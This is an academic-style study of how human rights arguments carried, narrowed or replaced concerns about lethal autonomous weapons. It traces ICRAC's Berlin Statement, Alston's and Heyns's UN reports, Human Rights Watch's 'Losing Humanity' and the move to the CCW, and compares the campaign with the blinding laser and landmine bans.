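# Human rights language in the campaign against lethal autonomous weapons

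## Autonomous weapons, human rights law and the UN bodies involved

Lethal autonomous weapons, which critics call killer robots, select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. Since 2012 a coalition of non-governmental organisations has campaigned for a treaty against them, making much of its case in the language of human rights. It appeals to the right to life and to human dignity, the equal worth of every person, which it says forbids treating anyone as a mere object. Independent experts appointed by the UN took up the same language, and governments have argued about the weapons in UN meetings ever since but have not yet agreed on a treaty.

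Some people behind the campaign worried that a machine would mistake a farmer for a fighter, others about machines making life-and-death decisions at all, and others about arms races and wars that escape human control. It is an open question how many of these fears entered UN texts through the language of human rights.

### What the weapons are

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict and tries to prevent suffering in war, explains how these weapons work. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors register heat, shape, movement, weight or radio signals, and it strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a certain type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot know in advance who or what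 the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.

A weapon can meet this definition without artificial intelligence. Landmines do, which is why the ICRC calls them rudimentary autonomous weapons. The ICRC excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves. It also excludes software that suggests targets to a human who then decides.

A more sophisticated weapon that plainly fits is the Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). It is a loitering munition, a cross between an uncrewed aircraft and a missile that can circle over an area until it finds something to attack. In its sales brochure *HARPY* (2025), IAI calls the weapon "fully autonomous" and says it searches for, identifies and destroys enemy radars. IAI's website says crews can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. So the crew chooses a region and a kind of target, and the Harpy finds the particular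 radar. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the political scientists Rosert and Sauer considered it probably the best example of an existing autonomous weapon, though one limited to a single narrow task.

A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon in that a human being, who may be thousands of kilometres away, still picks the target and decides to fire. In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, the South African lawyer Christof Heyns (2013) put the two at opposite ends of a scale, with humans "in the loop" for drones and "out of the loop" for autonomous weapons. Between them are weapons that a person supervises and can override. Heyns doubted that this supervision always gives people meaningful control, because a machine may reach its result in nanoseconds, using data that the supervisor has no practical way of seeing.

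Militaries have so far limited how they use most of these weapons. According to the ICRC, they typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with an operator watching. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening, with swarms under development and a wider range of targets. Rosert and Sauer write that critics are alarmed by the spread of autonomous targeting into offensive uses, and much less by the older defensive systems.

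### Two bodies of law

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, accepts that soldiers kill soldiers but limits whom they may attack and how. Under the rule of distinction, attackers must tell civilians from combatants and may not target civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Attackers also may not target soldiers who are surrendering, wounded or sick. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precaution requires commanders to do what is feasible to spare civilians, including verifying the target, choosing the less harmful means, and calling off the attack if the facts turn out to be different.

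Autonomous weapons make all of these rules harder to apply because the legal judgement comes before the strike. The ICRC insists that a human being must make that judgement, but the human makes it when activating the weapon. Commanders would have to satisfy themselves beforehand that every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. This may be possible with an enemy submarine, since it remains a military vessel. The ICRC's harder case is a utility truck that enemy soldiers have taken over, because fleeing civilians may be driving trucks of the same shape. People are harder still, because a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to shoulder it may look much alike to a sensor.

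International human rights law protects individuals against states in both peace and war. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right not to be killed arbitrarily, which Heyns noted that states may not suspend even in an emergency. Outside armed conflict, human rights law is far stricter than humanitarian law because it allows lethal force only as a last resort. A soldier at war may shoot an enemy soldier who is eating lunch, but a police officer who shot a suspect in the same situation would be killing unlawfully.

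The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights continues to apply during war, so human rights law and international humanitarian law can both apply to the same strike. An argument based on the right to life has to cover everyone the weapon might kill, as well as its use where there is no war, whereas an argument based on the humanitarian law principle of distinction is mainly about whether civilians are safe.

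### The organisations and the three UN forums

Human Rights Watch, a New York organisation that investigates abuses by governments and armed groups, has been the most visible advocate of a ban. It helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society groups. In *Killer Robots*, an overview of its work on the subject, Human Rights Watch objects to "delegating life-and-death decisions to machines" and lists ethical, legal, accountability and security problems. The coalition wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrictions on the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The ICRC, which works from humanitarian law, recommends nearly the same rules, with a prohibition on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable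 or aimed at people and limits on all others.

The campaign has had three UN bodies to work in, and their rules differ a good deal.

The Human Rights Council in Geneva consists of 47 states, which the UN General Assembly elects for three-year terms. All 193 UN members may join the discussion, but only the 47 may vote, according to the Sexual Rights Initiative's *What is the Human Rights Council?* A majority is enough to adopt a text. The Council's decisions are not binding, according to a booklet by the UN human rights office, OHCHR (2018), so it is limited to resolutions, inquiries and expert reports. The reports come largely from its special rapporteurs, each of whom investigates one subject or one country. They act in a personal capacity and the UN does not pay them, according to UN News (2024), which leaves them free to say what no government has approved. Heyns was the special rapporteur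 who dealt with unlawful killings when he brought autonomous weapons before the Council in 2013.

The second forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Its 128 parties can add protocols, as they did in 1995 for blinding lasers, and each protocol binds the states that accept it. The CCW is the only one of the three forums that can adopt binding rules on weapons within an existing treaty that the main military powers have joined. It decides by consensus, so a single objection can stop a decision. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that at the annual meeting in November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the others agreed to restrict observers' participation, and the whole meeting was held informally.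 The consensus rule also governs the convention's Group of Governmental Experts, which has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. According to the convention's official report (UNODA, 2025), the group's mandate was to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch blames years of stalemate largely on states that used the consensus rule against progress, in the organisation's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the parties gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

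Disarmament also comes before the First Committee of the General Assembly, in which every UN member state has a seat. The committee can decide by majority vote, and its draft resolutions then go to the full Assembly. Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but they can open treaty negotiations, as one did in 2016 for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no single government can veto them. The weakness of this route is that states that dislike a treaty can decline to join it, and none of the nuclear powers joined that one.

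When states could not agree within the CCW on anti-personnel landmines, and later on cluster munitions, like-minded groups of them negotiated bans outside the UN, as Rosert and Sauer recount. Rosert and Sauer also point out that human dignity carries little weight within the CCW, a convention about humanitarian law, and expect arguments based on it to be better received in the General Assembly.

### Six strands of concern

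Rosert and Sauer sort the objections to autonomous weapons into strategic, military, ethical and legal ones. Sorting them by what people fear will happen gives six strands and works better for tracing what became of each worry.

The most prominent fear is that an autonomous weapon will wrongfully kill someone by mistake. Heyns's example is a civilian holding a large piece of metal, whom the weapon would have to distinguish from a fighter in plain clothes. Human Rights Watch and its partners now also list algorithmic bias among their concerns, which is part of the same problem because it makes errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others. This objection depends on the state of the technology. Heyns granted that a robot does not panic and can hold its fire until someone shoots at it, and Rosert and Sauer warn that better sensors could one day make the objection obsolete.

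The delegation objection holds that a machine should not make the decision to kill, however accurate it is. Heyns asked whether letting machines make that decision might be inherently wrong, even if the weapons saved lives on average. He extended the question to the killing of enemy fighters, whom soldiers may lawfully kill. He wrote that if it is inherently wrong, no other consideration can justify using the weapons.

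A separate concern is that nobody may be held accountable for an unlawful killing. When a soldier commits a war crime, a court can try the soldier and sometimes the commander. A machine cannot stand trial, and a commander is criminally liable only if he knew or should have known what would happen, which is hard to show when nobody fully understands the software. Heyns considered whether programmers, manufacturers, officers or politicians could be held responsible for a death, and feared that none of them might be. The ICRC takes the firmer position that a human always decides to launch the weapon and remains accountable for the lawfulness of the attack, though this leaves open whether a court could establish the responsibility that the ICRC says that person ought to bear.

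Governments could also use the weapons against their own population. Heyns gave the suppression of demonstrations and domestic enemies as examples, and cited the observation that robots neither question their commanders nor stage coups. This strand depends on human rights law more than the other five do, because humanitarian law does not apply to peacetime policing.

One fear is that autonomous weapons could let a few people carry out mass killings. An army needs thousands of willing participants to massacre a city, but a small group with enough of these weapons might not. Heyns did not raise this as a separate concern, though he listed allowing "fewer personnel to do more" among the military attractions of uncrewed systems. The closest point in the ICRC's paper is a warning that swarms used against people could keep striking soldiers who are already wounded or surrendering, leaving no survivors.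 According to Anews, the UN human rights office has warned that anti-personnel autonomous weapons could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations.

The last group of concerns is arms races, escalation and loss of control, which threaten whole societies more than individual victims. States may rush to build the weapons because rivals are building them. Governments may go to war more readily when few of their own soldiers can die. Opposing systems may interact in ways that neither side foresaw, and failures may cascade faster than people can react. "Control" has two meanings in these debates that are easily confused. A commander may lose control of a particular strike, or governments may lose control of a conflict or an arms race even though every commander fully understood the weapons.

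The choice of legal vocabulary affects which of these issues are discussed. The ICRC's paper covers only humanitarian law and expressly sets aside accountability, ethics, law enforcement, human rights law and the risks of proliferation. These subjects fall outside an analysis of how soldiers must conduct attacks, though the ICRC has written about several of them elsewhere.

### Carried, narrowed or replaced

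To judge whether human rights language preserved the whole concern about autonomous weapons, each part of the concern has to be traced separately through texts written after that language took hold. Rights language preserved a part if later texts still give it some operative effect, meaning that they forbid or require something because of it, or at least start a process. A mention in a preamble is weak evidence. If a part dropped out, rights language narrowed the concern. If it survived in different terms, those terms replaced rights language.

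It is hard to judge when new wording has replaced a strand of the campaign's argument. Meaningful human control, the demand that people keep enough understanding of and power over each use of force to be responsible for it, could stand in for the delegation objection or for accountability. It would do much less about arms races, because two states can race to build weapons that are each under perfect control. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people would give those who object to delegation most of what they want, but for a different reason. The ICRC's legal case rests on the difficulty of recognising protected persons, and a much better machine might weaken that case. A strand should therefore count as replaced only if the new wording still addresses the original fear, even if it forbids the same weapon.

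The conclusion that the concern narrowed needs two qualifications. Part of the concern may be missing from a CCW text because the convention deals with humanitarian law or because one government struck it out, not because of the campaign's choice of words. Mass killing was also hardly present in Heyns's report, so it could not drop out of the rights documents later. Leaving it out from the start still narrows the concern if people were already voicing that fear elsewhere.

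## The documentary record: how the issue reached the UN, 2009 to 2014

### The arms-control warning

Academics were calling for limits on armed robots three years before Human Rights Watch took up the subject, and they treated it as a problem of arms control. In September 2009 the physicist Jürgen Altmann, the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Rob Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in Sheffield. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) asked governments to start discussing an arms control regime because military robots endangered "peace and international security" and civilians in war. It listed first the risk that robots might lower the threshold of armed conflict, and second a ban on armed autonomous systems, on the ground that machines should not decide to kill people. It also proposed limits on the range and weapons of remotely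 controlled systems, a ban on arming any unmanned system with nuclear weapons, and a ban on robot weapons in space.

In a 2010 interview on the Austrian Ministry of Defence's website, Altmann said the committee would work out concrete proposals, present them to experts in Berlin, and hope that some states would take the initiative. *Arms Control for Robots* (2010), an announcement by the German peace research foundation Bundesstiftung Friedensforschung, gives the workshop's dates as 20 to 22 September 2010, though ICRAC dates the resulting Berlin Statement to October. According to a *New York Times* article that ICRAC reposted, the participants included artificial intelligence researchers, arms control specialists, human rights advocates and government officials. A majority voted for the statement, while others disagreed with its wording or with the ethics and strategy behind it. Twenty-one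 people signed it by name, including Frank Sauer, who later wrote *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* with Elvira Rosert.

The signatories raised four of the six strands of concern. They wrote mostly about the large-scale risks, warning that armed robots could speed up warfare, undermine existing arms controls, worsen the dangers of asymmetric warfare and destabilise regional and global security. They covered wrongful killing and accountability in a single sentence, which mentions indiscriminate and disproportionate force and obscured responsibility for war crimes. They gave the delegation objection its own paragraph. They did not mention governments turning the weapons on their own people, or small groups using them for mass killing. Their proposed limits on very small armed systems and on the number of armed systems per state would have made mass killing harder, but they did not give that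 as a reason. Although human rights advocates attended the workshop, the statement does not refer to human rights or dignity.

The Berlin version of the delegation objection was much broader than the one defined earlier. In a note to the text, the signatories listed four decisions that they wanted to keep from machines: killing a person, injuring or incapacitating a person, starting combat between military units, and starting a war. A machine could therefore violate the principle without choosing a human target. The signatories accepted that this restriction might make armed robots less effective, particularly against each other, and they welcomed that as a form of arms control. They hoped it would help prevent "the loss of human control over the maintenance of security", over lethal force and over the conduct of war, so the objection to delegation and the fear of losing control on a large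 scale were parts of a single argument. They were prepared to make exceptions for long-established automated defences and for cases where automation was needed to protect human life from an immediate threat.

### From drones to robots

The subject reached the UN's human rights experts through Philip Alston's investigation of American drone strikes. Alston, an Australian lawyer, was Heyns's predecessor as special rapporteur on unlawful killings. UN News' *UN rights expert voices concern over use of unmanned drones* (2009) reports that in October 2009 he told the General Assembly's Third Committee, which handles social and humanitarian questions, that his concern had "grown dramatically" in recent months. In June 2010 he presented a study to the Human Rights Council that criticised the United States, Israel and Russia for claiming too broad a right to carry out targeted killings.

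Alston turned to autonomous weapons two months later, in a report to the General Assembly. *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Alston, 2010) has eight paragraphs on how investigators could use mobile phones and satellite images, six on targeted killings and 28 on robots. The report is dated 23 August 2010, four weeks before the Berlin workshop, so the Berlin Statement cannot have inspired it. But Alston knew the work of ICRAC's founders, and cited Asaro, Sharkey and Sparrow.

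Alston complained that human rights organisations regarded military robots as an exotic topic that could wait until the weapons were in use. He thought this understandable, since floods, massacres and gang killings seemed more pressing and few human rights experts understood the technology. He also saw a divide between North and South, because rich countries had the money and knowledge to build the robots while poorer countries would suffer more of the consequences.

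He devoted 16 paragraphs to concerns, and the first substantive ones are about who would be responsible if a robot killed civilians unlawfully. The next six cover whether robots could comply with the law and how anyone would test them. He cited research in which operators performed on average 50 per cent worse when controlling even two unmanned aircraft at once, which suggested that one person could not safely supervise a swarm. He also warned that insurgents or terrorists might hack the robots, and that unmanned aircraft might become capable of nuclear strikes before anyone had developed safeguards. In the last paragraph of the section, he raised the possibility that robots would make it easier to go to war.

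Alston gave the right to life as his reason for examining the technology early, but he didn't use it to argue against machine killing, and he didn't appeal to dignity. He wanted the Secretary-General to convene an expert group, mainly to ensure that robots would be at least as safe as comparable manned systems, pass tests before deployment and record what they did. He said the group "could address" whether lethal force should ever be fully automated. He was much more open to the technology than the Berlin signatories were.

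### "Losing Humanity"

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published the 50-page report *Losing Humanity* on 19 November 2012. In its summary, *Losing Humanity* quotes Alston's remark that human rights and humanitarian organisations had hardly examined the subject, then states its own "primary concern", the protection of civilians in wartime.

The paper first makes the legal argument that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with the rules of distinction, proportionality and military necessity, because these often require human judgement. To tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, for example, a soldier has to understand what the person intends. The paper adds that the weapons would probably violate the Martens clause, the treaty rule that the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people where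 no specific law applies.

They next discuss non-legal restraints on killing. Soldiers may feel compassion and hold back, whereas a dictator could use robots against his own people "without fear their troops would turn on them". Political leaders might go to war more readily if their own soldiers were not at risk. They discuss accountability last. The summary gives one sentence to repression and two to the resort to war, and presents both as dangers to civilians. Their reasons for a ban do not include arms races and instability between states, which came first in the Berlin Statement.

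Although a human rights organisation published the report, its summary and recommendations do not mention the right to life or human dignity. Most of its argument would have suited an ICRC publication equally well. The report also gives little emphasis to the delegation objection, mentioning the ethics of handing life-and-death decisions to machines as one of several topics that specialists had debated. The objection is more prominent in the press release, where Human Rights Watch (2012) opens with the danger to civilians in armed conflict and soon moves on to a quotation about giving machines the power to decide who lives and dies.

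*Losing Humanity* made stronger recommendations than Alston had. It urged all states to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons by treaty and in national law, and asked roboticists to write a code of conduct. Its proposed ban did not cover remotely piloted drones, which the Berlin signatories had also wanted to restrict.

Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began work in April 2013, with Human Rights Watch as coordinator. The campaign called for the same pre-emptive ban on development, production and use.

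### Heyns's report, section by section

Heyns described his report to the Human Rights Council, dated 9 April 2013, as "a call for pause". He argued that governments usually know little about the risks of a new weapon before it exists, and that afterwards vested interests may prevent them from controlling it. An arms race could make this worse if only some states had the technology. After an introduction and a long section on definitions and existing systems, the report has 43 paragraphs on objections to the weapons.

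Heyns began with six paragraphs on the decision to go to war. People hesitate to fight, he wrote, because they do not want to be killed, to lose loved ones or to kill others. If robots did the fighting, the public of the attacking state might lose interest and leave war to the government as a financial or diplomatic matter. Heyns considered the objection that this reasoning would also count against smart bombs and every other invention that spares soldiers. He answered that lowering the risk to soldiers is different from removing it, since war without any risk to one side is closer to one-sided killing. The line is hard to draw, because high-altitude bombing already brings the risk close to zero, and Heyns described the robots as an extreme case of the same problem. His next point, that more frequent wars could raise the total number of deaths even if each war killed fewer people, does not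 depend on where the line falls.

The section on the law of war is the longest of the sections on objections, at twelve paragraphs, and it is more cautious than "Losing Humanity". Heyns thought the weapons might comply with the law in some situations, such as when a system only returned fire on a traditional battlefield, and fail in others. He also reported an argument that armies might have a duty to use robots if robots came to obey the law better than soldiers do.

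Heyns devoted seven paragraphs to accountability. He discussed the gap in responsibility and ways to close it, such as naming the responsible person before deployment, requiring the weapon to record its actions, or dividing responsibility among several people.

He then devoted four paragraphs to the use of the weapons outside armed conflict. He had in mind repression at home and the pursuit of suspected terrorists in countries where there is no war. He feared that governments would come to see the whole world as "a single, large and perpetual battlefield".

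Heyns discussed proliferation mostly in three paragraphs on states without the weapons. He wrote that enemies who found no soldiers to shoot at might attack the civilians of the state that sent the robots. Other states would buy or build their own robots, and armed groups might acquire them. He also mentioned, in part of a sentence, that problems might arise when the algorithms of opposing forces interacted. This is the closest he came to the fear that autonomous systems could escalate a conflict by reacting to each other.

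Heyns gave the delegation objection nine paragraphs, more than any other subject except the law of war. He included Asaro's argument that a killing without a human decision is inherently arbitrary. He also wrote that after the two world wars, people who had personally taken the central military decisions resolved to found the United Nations. He took this as evidence that human responsibility for killing can restrain later generations from war. This argument connected the delegation objection with international peace, as had been done earlier in Berlin.

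Two paragraphs of "other concerns" cover risks including hacking, malfunctions and the theft of weapons by criminal cartels. Heyns warned that even unlikely errors could be catastrophic. The last nine paragraphs before the conclusions compare existing treaties and softer rules as possible models. He praised a November 2012 US Department of Defense directive, which allowed lethal autonomous weapons only after special approval, as a form of moratorium.

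In his conclusions, Heyns returned to the large-scale risks. He feared permanent low-level armed conflict and damage to the international legal system's ability "to preserve a minimum world order". He warned that the matter would "quite literally, be taken out of human hands" if governments waited too long.

His main recommendation was that the Council call on all states to declare national moratoria on "at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use" of the weapons. The moratoria would last until states had agreed on an international framework. Unlike Human Rights Watch and the Berlin signatories, he did not name development, though "at least" allowed states to include it. He had noted earlier that governments are reluctant to regulate development because of the freedom of scientific research. He also asked the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights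 to convene a panel of experts in law, robotics, military operations, diplomacy, ethics and other fields. The panel would report within a year on the technology, the legal, ethical and policy issues, and a possible framework.

A moratorium would have addressed all of these concerns, since a weapon that nobody buys or deploys cannot start an arms race or be used to suppress a demonstration. The panel's task covered them less evenly. It did not specifically require the experts to study arms races or escalation, although they could have done so under the heading of policy.

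### What changed between 2010 and 2013

| Document | First argument | Law of war | Right to life | Dignity | Domestic repression | International stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin Statement, ICRAC | Danger to peace and international security | One sentence | Absent | Absent | Absent | Most of the text |
| Alston, August 2010 | Responsibility for unlawful killings | Most of six paragraphs on safeguards | A reason for early action | Absent | Absent | One paragraph on the resort to war |
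| "Losing Humanity" (summary), Human Rights Watch | Protection of civilians in war | The main argument | Absent | Absent | One sentence | Two sentences on the resort to war |
| Heyns, April 2013 | Easier resort to war | Twelve paragraphs | Named as the basis of the inquiry, without its own section | Absent | Part of four paragraphs on use outside armed conflict | Six paragraphs on the resort to war, one on proliferation |

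Counting paragraphs is a crude way to measure emphasis, but the count is evidence against the simple account that human rights experts pushed the large-scale risks aside. Heyns put the resort to war first and wrote far more about it than Alston had. He also added repression, which the Berlin signatories had left out. "Losing Humanity" is the narrowest of the four documents on these points, and its summary relies on humanitarian law much more than on human rights.

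Some proposals disappeared. The Berlin signatories wanted to keep nuclear weapons off new remotely controlled and autonomous systems, and Alston mentioned the danger, but Heyns referred to nuclear bombs only as an earlier revolution in warfare, and Human Rights Watch and Harvard made no recommendation about them. The proposals to cap the number of armed robots and to ban them from space are also missing from both sets of recommendations. The decision to kill a person stayed at the centre of the debate, but the principle no longer covered the decision to start a battle or a war, which the Berlin signatories had also wanted to keep from machines.

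The campaign's summary of Heyns's report shows which of his points it found most useful. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report of the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) is a four-page synopsis issued on 21 May, shortly before he presented the report. The campaign moved compliance with humanitarian law to the top of the list and put accountability second. The resort to war, which Heyns had discussed first, came third, followed by proliferation and arms races, repression, and hacking. The campaign presented the delegation objection separately, as the fundamental question. It kept the large-scale risks but did not use the words "right to life" or "dignity", though it was summarising a report by the UN's expert on unlawful killing.

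### The Council debate of 30 May 2013

States discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum for the first time on 30 May 2013, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013). Article 36, a British organisation, belonged to the campaign and so had an interest in the outcome. It counted 24 states in the discussion and named 16 of them, along with the European Union. Heyns warned the Council of "mechanical slaughter" and asked for a "collective pause".

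Article 36 listed eleven states as seriously concerned: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Indonesia, Mexico, Morocco, Pakistan, Sierra Leone and Switzerland. Brazil and Switzerland opposed letting machines make lethal decisions. Mexico and Sierra Leone raised accountability. Argentina, speaking for the Latin American and Caribbean group, worried that armed conflict would become normal and that the weapons could start an arms race. Morocco, which wanted to examine the issue in light of human rights requirements, is the only state that Article 36 recorded as making an explicitly human rights argument.

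The speakers also differed over what to do. Cuba and Sierra Leone supported a moratorium. Pakistan wanted a pre-emptive ban like the one on blinding lasers, and Mexico wanted regulation. The United Kingdom opposed both a moratorium and a ban because it considered existing law sufficient. According to Article 36, it was the only state to reject Heyns's recommendation, which set it apart from close allies such as the United States, France and Germany. But those allies had not endorsed a moratorium either. The United States, Germany, Austria, Switzerland and the European Union said they were willing to continue the discussion.

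In Article 36's account, nobody objected to the Council hearing the report, but several speakers wanted the subject moved elsewhere. Brazil and France proposed the CCW, and the European Union asked for another UN forum that focused on arms control. They held different views of the weapons. Brazil had said that robots should not make lethal decisions, while the European Union agreed with the United Kingdom that existing law was enough.

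Before Heyns presented his report, the campaign held an event for governments at which Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch and Peter Asaro called for meaningful human control. According to Article 36, they meant control over how weapon systems operate and, fundamentally, over "each individual strike". The Berlin signatories had also wanted humans to keep control of the conduct of war as a whole.

### The move to the weapons convention

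The campaign kept raising the large-scale risks as the subject moved towards the CCW. In questions and answers from October 2013, Human Rights Watch warned that if one nation acquired the weapons, others might feel they had to follow "to avoid falling behind in a robotic arms race". It discussed the protection of civilians only after this warning. It concluded that a human being should make any decision to use lethal force against a human being, which is again narrower than the Berlin principle.

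In November 2013 the CCW's 117 parties agreed to hold a meeting of experts the following May. Human Rights Watch notes that they called the subject "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Heyns had asked for moratoria and an expert panel under the High Commissioner for Human Rights, but the parties agreed only to discuss the subject among themselves.

The meeting took place in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. The ICRC's statement there, *Autonomous weapons* (2014), presented the results of an expert meeting it had held in March on the "technical, military, legal and humanitarian issues". This list includes neither human rights nor the risk of arms races, but because the ICRC focuses on humanitarian law, the omission is weak evidence of what the diplomats thought. The change of forum mattered more for concerns about repression, since humanitarian law does not cover peacetime policing.

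### What caused the UN to act

ICRAC had asked for talks in 2009 and hoped that some state would start them. The first debate among governments came nearly four years later and was about Heyns's annual report as special rapporteur. The Human Rights Council regularly let Heyns address it on a subject of his choice, and he needed no government to sponsor him. The documents are therefore good evidence that human rights institutions brought the issue to the UN, but weaker evidence that human rights arguments did. Objections based on humanitarian law took up more of Heyns's report than any others, he did not mention dignity, and only one state is on record as responding in terms of human rights.

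The documents also refer to each other. Human Rights Watch and Harvard quoted Alston. Heyns cited "Losing Humanity", named ICRAC as a supporter of a ban, and wrote that he was repeating and strengthening Alston's proposal. But the special rapporteurs' interest in robots probably did not depend on the campaign, and Heyns might well have written about them if Human Rights Watch had published nothing. He thanked Sarah Knuckey of New York University for background materials and for hosting an expert consultation in October 2012, a month before "Losing Humanity" appeared. Alston had already thanked her for her work on his 2010 report.

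The US Department of Defense issued its directive on autonomous weapons on 21 November 2012, two days after "Losing Humanity" came out. The closeness of the dates isn't evidence that the report prompted the directive, because two days is far too short a time to write a policy of that kind.

The drone debate makes the cause even harder to isolate. By May 2013 UN human rights experts had been criticising drone strikes for more than three years. Heyns expected governments to use autonomous weapons for targeted killings too, and he presented them as the next step after drones. Delegates who had already argued about remote-controlled killing may have needed little persuading that killing without an operator deserved a discussion, whatever vocabulary its critics used. In that case, human rights language would have had much of its effect before the campaign existed, since Alston had criticised drone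 strikes partly in terms of the right to life.

The same history may also explain why the issue left the Council. Alston complained in 2010 that the United States had not responded to the substance of his study of targeted killings, and that Israel and Russia had ignored it. Governments that expected more criticism over drones had a reason to prefer the CCW, a weapons forum where they could block any decision. Supporters of a ban also had a reason to prefer it, because it could adopt binding rules and the Council could not. Both motives would have led to the same decision in November 2013, so the order of events cannot show which mattered more.

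## Interviews, case comparisons and content analysis of the campaign

### How large organisations choose their causes

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, began following the case of autonomous weapons in 2007, five years before Human Rights Watch published "Losing Humanity". Because she chose the case before anyone could know how it would turn out, her evidence is more useful than evidence from a campaign picked because it had succeeded.

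Carpenter (2014), in *"Lost" Causes*, asked why influential organisations take up some issues and neglect others. At a meeting in Cologne in December 2006, she had watched activists present case data, statistics and rights-based arguments on behalf of children born to local women and foreign soldiers in wartime. The representative of UNICEF, the UN children's fund, was not persuaded that the organisation should treat these children as a specific group. For the book, Carpenter used surveys and website content to identify the issues on the agenda, and focus groups to learn what people working in the field preferred. She also tracked three new campaigns, which sought to compensate civilians harmed in war, end infant male circumcision and ban fully autonomous weapons.

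Carpenter concluded that whether an issue survives depends on relationships, including those among organisations, among individuals and among issues, rather than on its merit or the receptiveness of the outside world. For example, a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva says that child soldiers, conflict diamonds and landmines reached the global agenda when a mainstream organisation adopted them, however tirelessly individuals had raised them before.

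Autonomous weapons fit this pattern well. Carpenter's *The Politics of Advocacy*, a World Politics Review article introducing her book, recounts that other advocacy groups had virtually ignored the scholars' calls for a ban. Within a month of the Human Rights Watch report, nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign, and thirty sent people to a conference in London in April 2013. This puzzled Carpenter because the weapons did not, in her view, yet exist and the public had barely heard of them. The same organisations were not seeking a ban on drones, which the public knew about, or on depleted uranium munitions, which critics said were harming the health of thousands.

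Two cases in Carpenter's research also give reason to doubt that rights language is enough to get an issue adopted. The activists in Cologne made arguments about rights to a UN agency that works on children's rights, and failed. Opponents of infant circumcision appealed to bodily integrity, but according to Duck of Minerva the human rights movement gave them little consideration. These are only two cases, though, and much of Carpenter's evidence comes from talking to the people who make such decisions, who may not know or admit their reasons.

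### The question Human Rights Watch asked first

From 2010 to 2013, the scholars who founded ICRAC raised awareness of the weapons among experts and academics. Their warnings gained political traction only after Human Rights Watch took up the subject, and the emphasis of the argument changed in the process. Rosert and Sauer, citing Carpenter, report that when Human Rights Watch began work on the weapons in 2011, it was most interested in whether they were "inherently indiscriminate".

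In humanitarian law, a weapon is indiscriminate if soldiers cannot aim it at a specific military target or cannot confine its effects to one. Campaigners had used this charge successfully against landmines. Human Rights Watch had helped to launch the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992 and sat on its steering committee. Carpenter's finding that organisations judge an issue partly by its connections to other issues probably explains the choice of question. An organisation that had helped to ban one weapon for being indiscriminate would naturally look for the same defect in another.

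The year before, the Berlin signatories had asked which decisions people should keep for themselves, including the decision to start a war. Whether a weapon is indiscriminate is a much narrower question, which depends on what happens to civilians when someone uses it. That test would not rule out perfectly accurate robots or an arms race to build them.

### Blinding lasers, landmines and robots

Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, compared the campaign with two earlier ones that ended in bans. Drawing on research into how international norms arise, they sorted the things that successful campaigns do into three groups. The first concerns the issue, which campaigners need to describe in simple, concrete and emotional terms and should attach to rules that states already accept. The second concerns people and organisations, and includes winning over influential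 groups, shaming governments, supplying expertise and building coalitions. The third is the choice of forum, which campaigners can accept, reform or leave.

| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel landmines | Autonomous weapons, up to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Blinding is cruel | Mines maim civilians | "Killer robots" |
| Harm that people could picture | Permanent blindness | Lost limbs, shown in photographs and hospital data | No typical injury and no known victims |
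| Main rule of humanitarian law | No unnecessary suffering | Distinction | Distinction, though the violation is disputed |
| What the ban would cover | A recognisable kind of weapon | A recognisable kind of weapon | A function that almost any weapon could acquire |
| Leading governments | Sweden and France | Canada | None |
| Forum | The CCW | A conference process outside the UN | The CCW |

Blinding lasers are the closer parallel in that states banned them before armies deployed them. At first the issue had the same problem as killer robots, because diplomats in the 1970s classed lasers as future weapons, which seemed less urgent than napalm. It advanced after campaigners addressed lasers separately and talked about blindness, an injury everyone could imagine. The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 and quietly lobbied governments. The United States first opposed a ban and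 later became a leading supporter, but it insisted on a narrow text. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, but the protocol adopted in October 1995 followed the American and British position and covered only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness.

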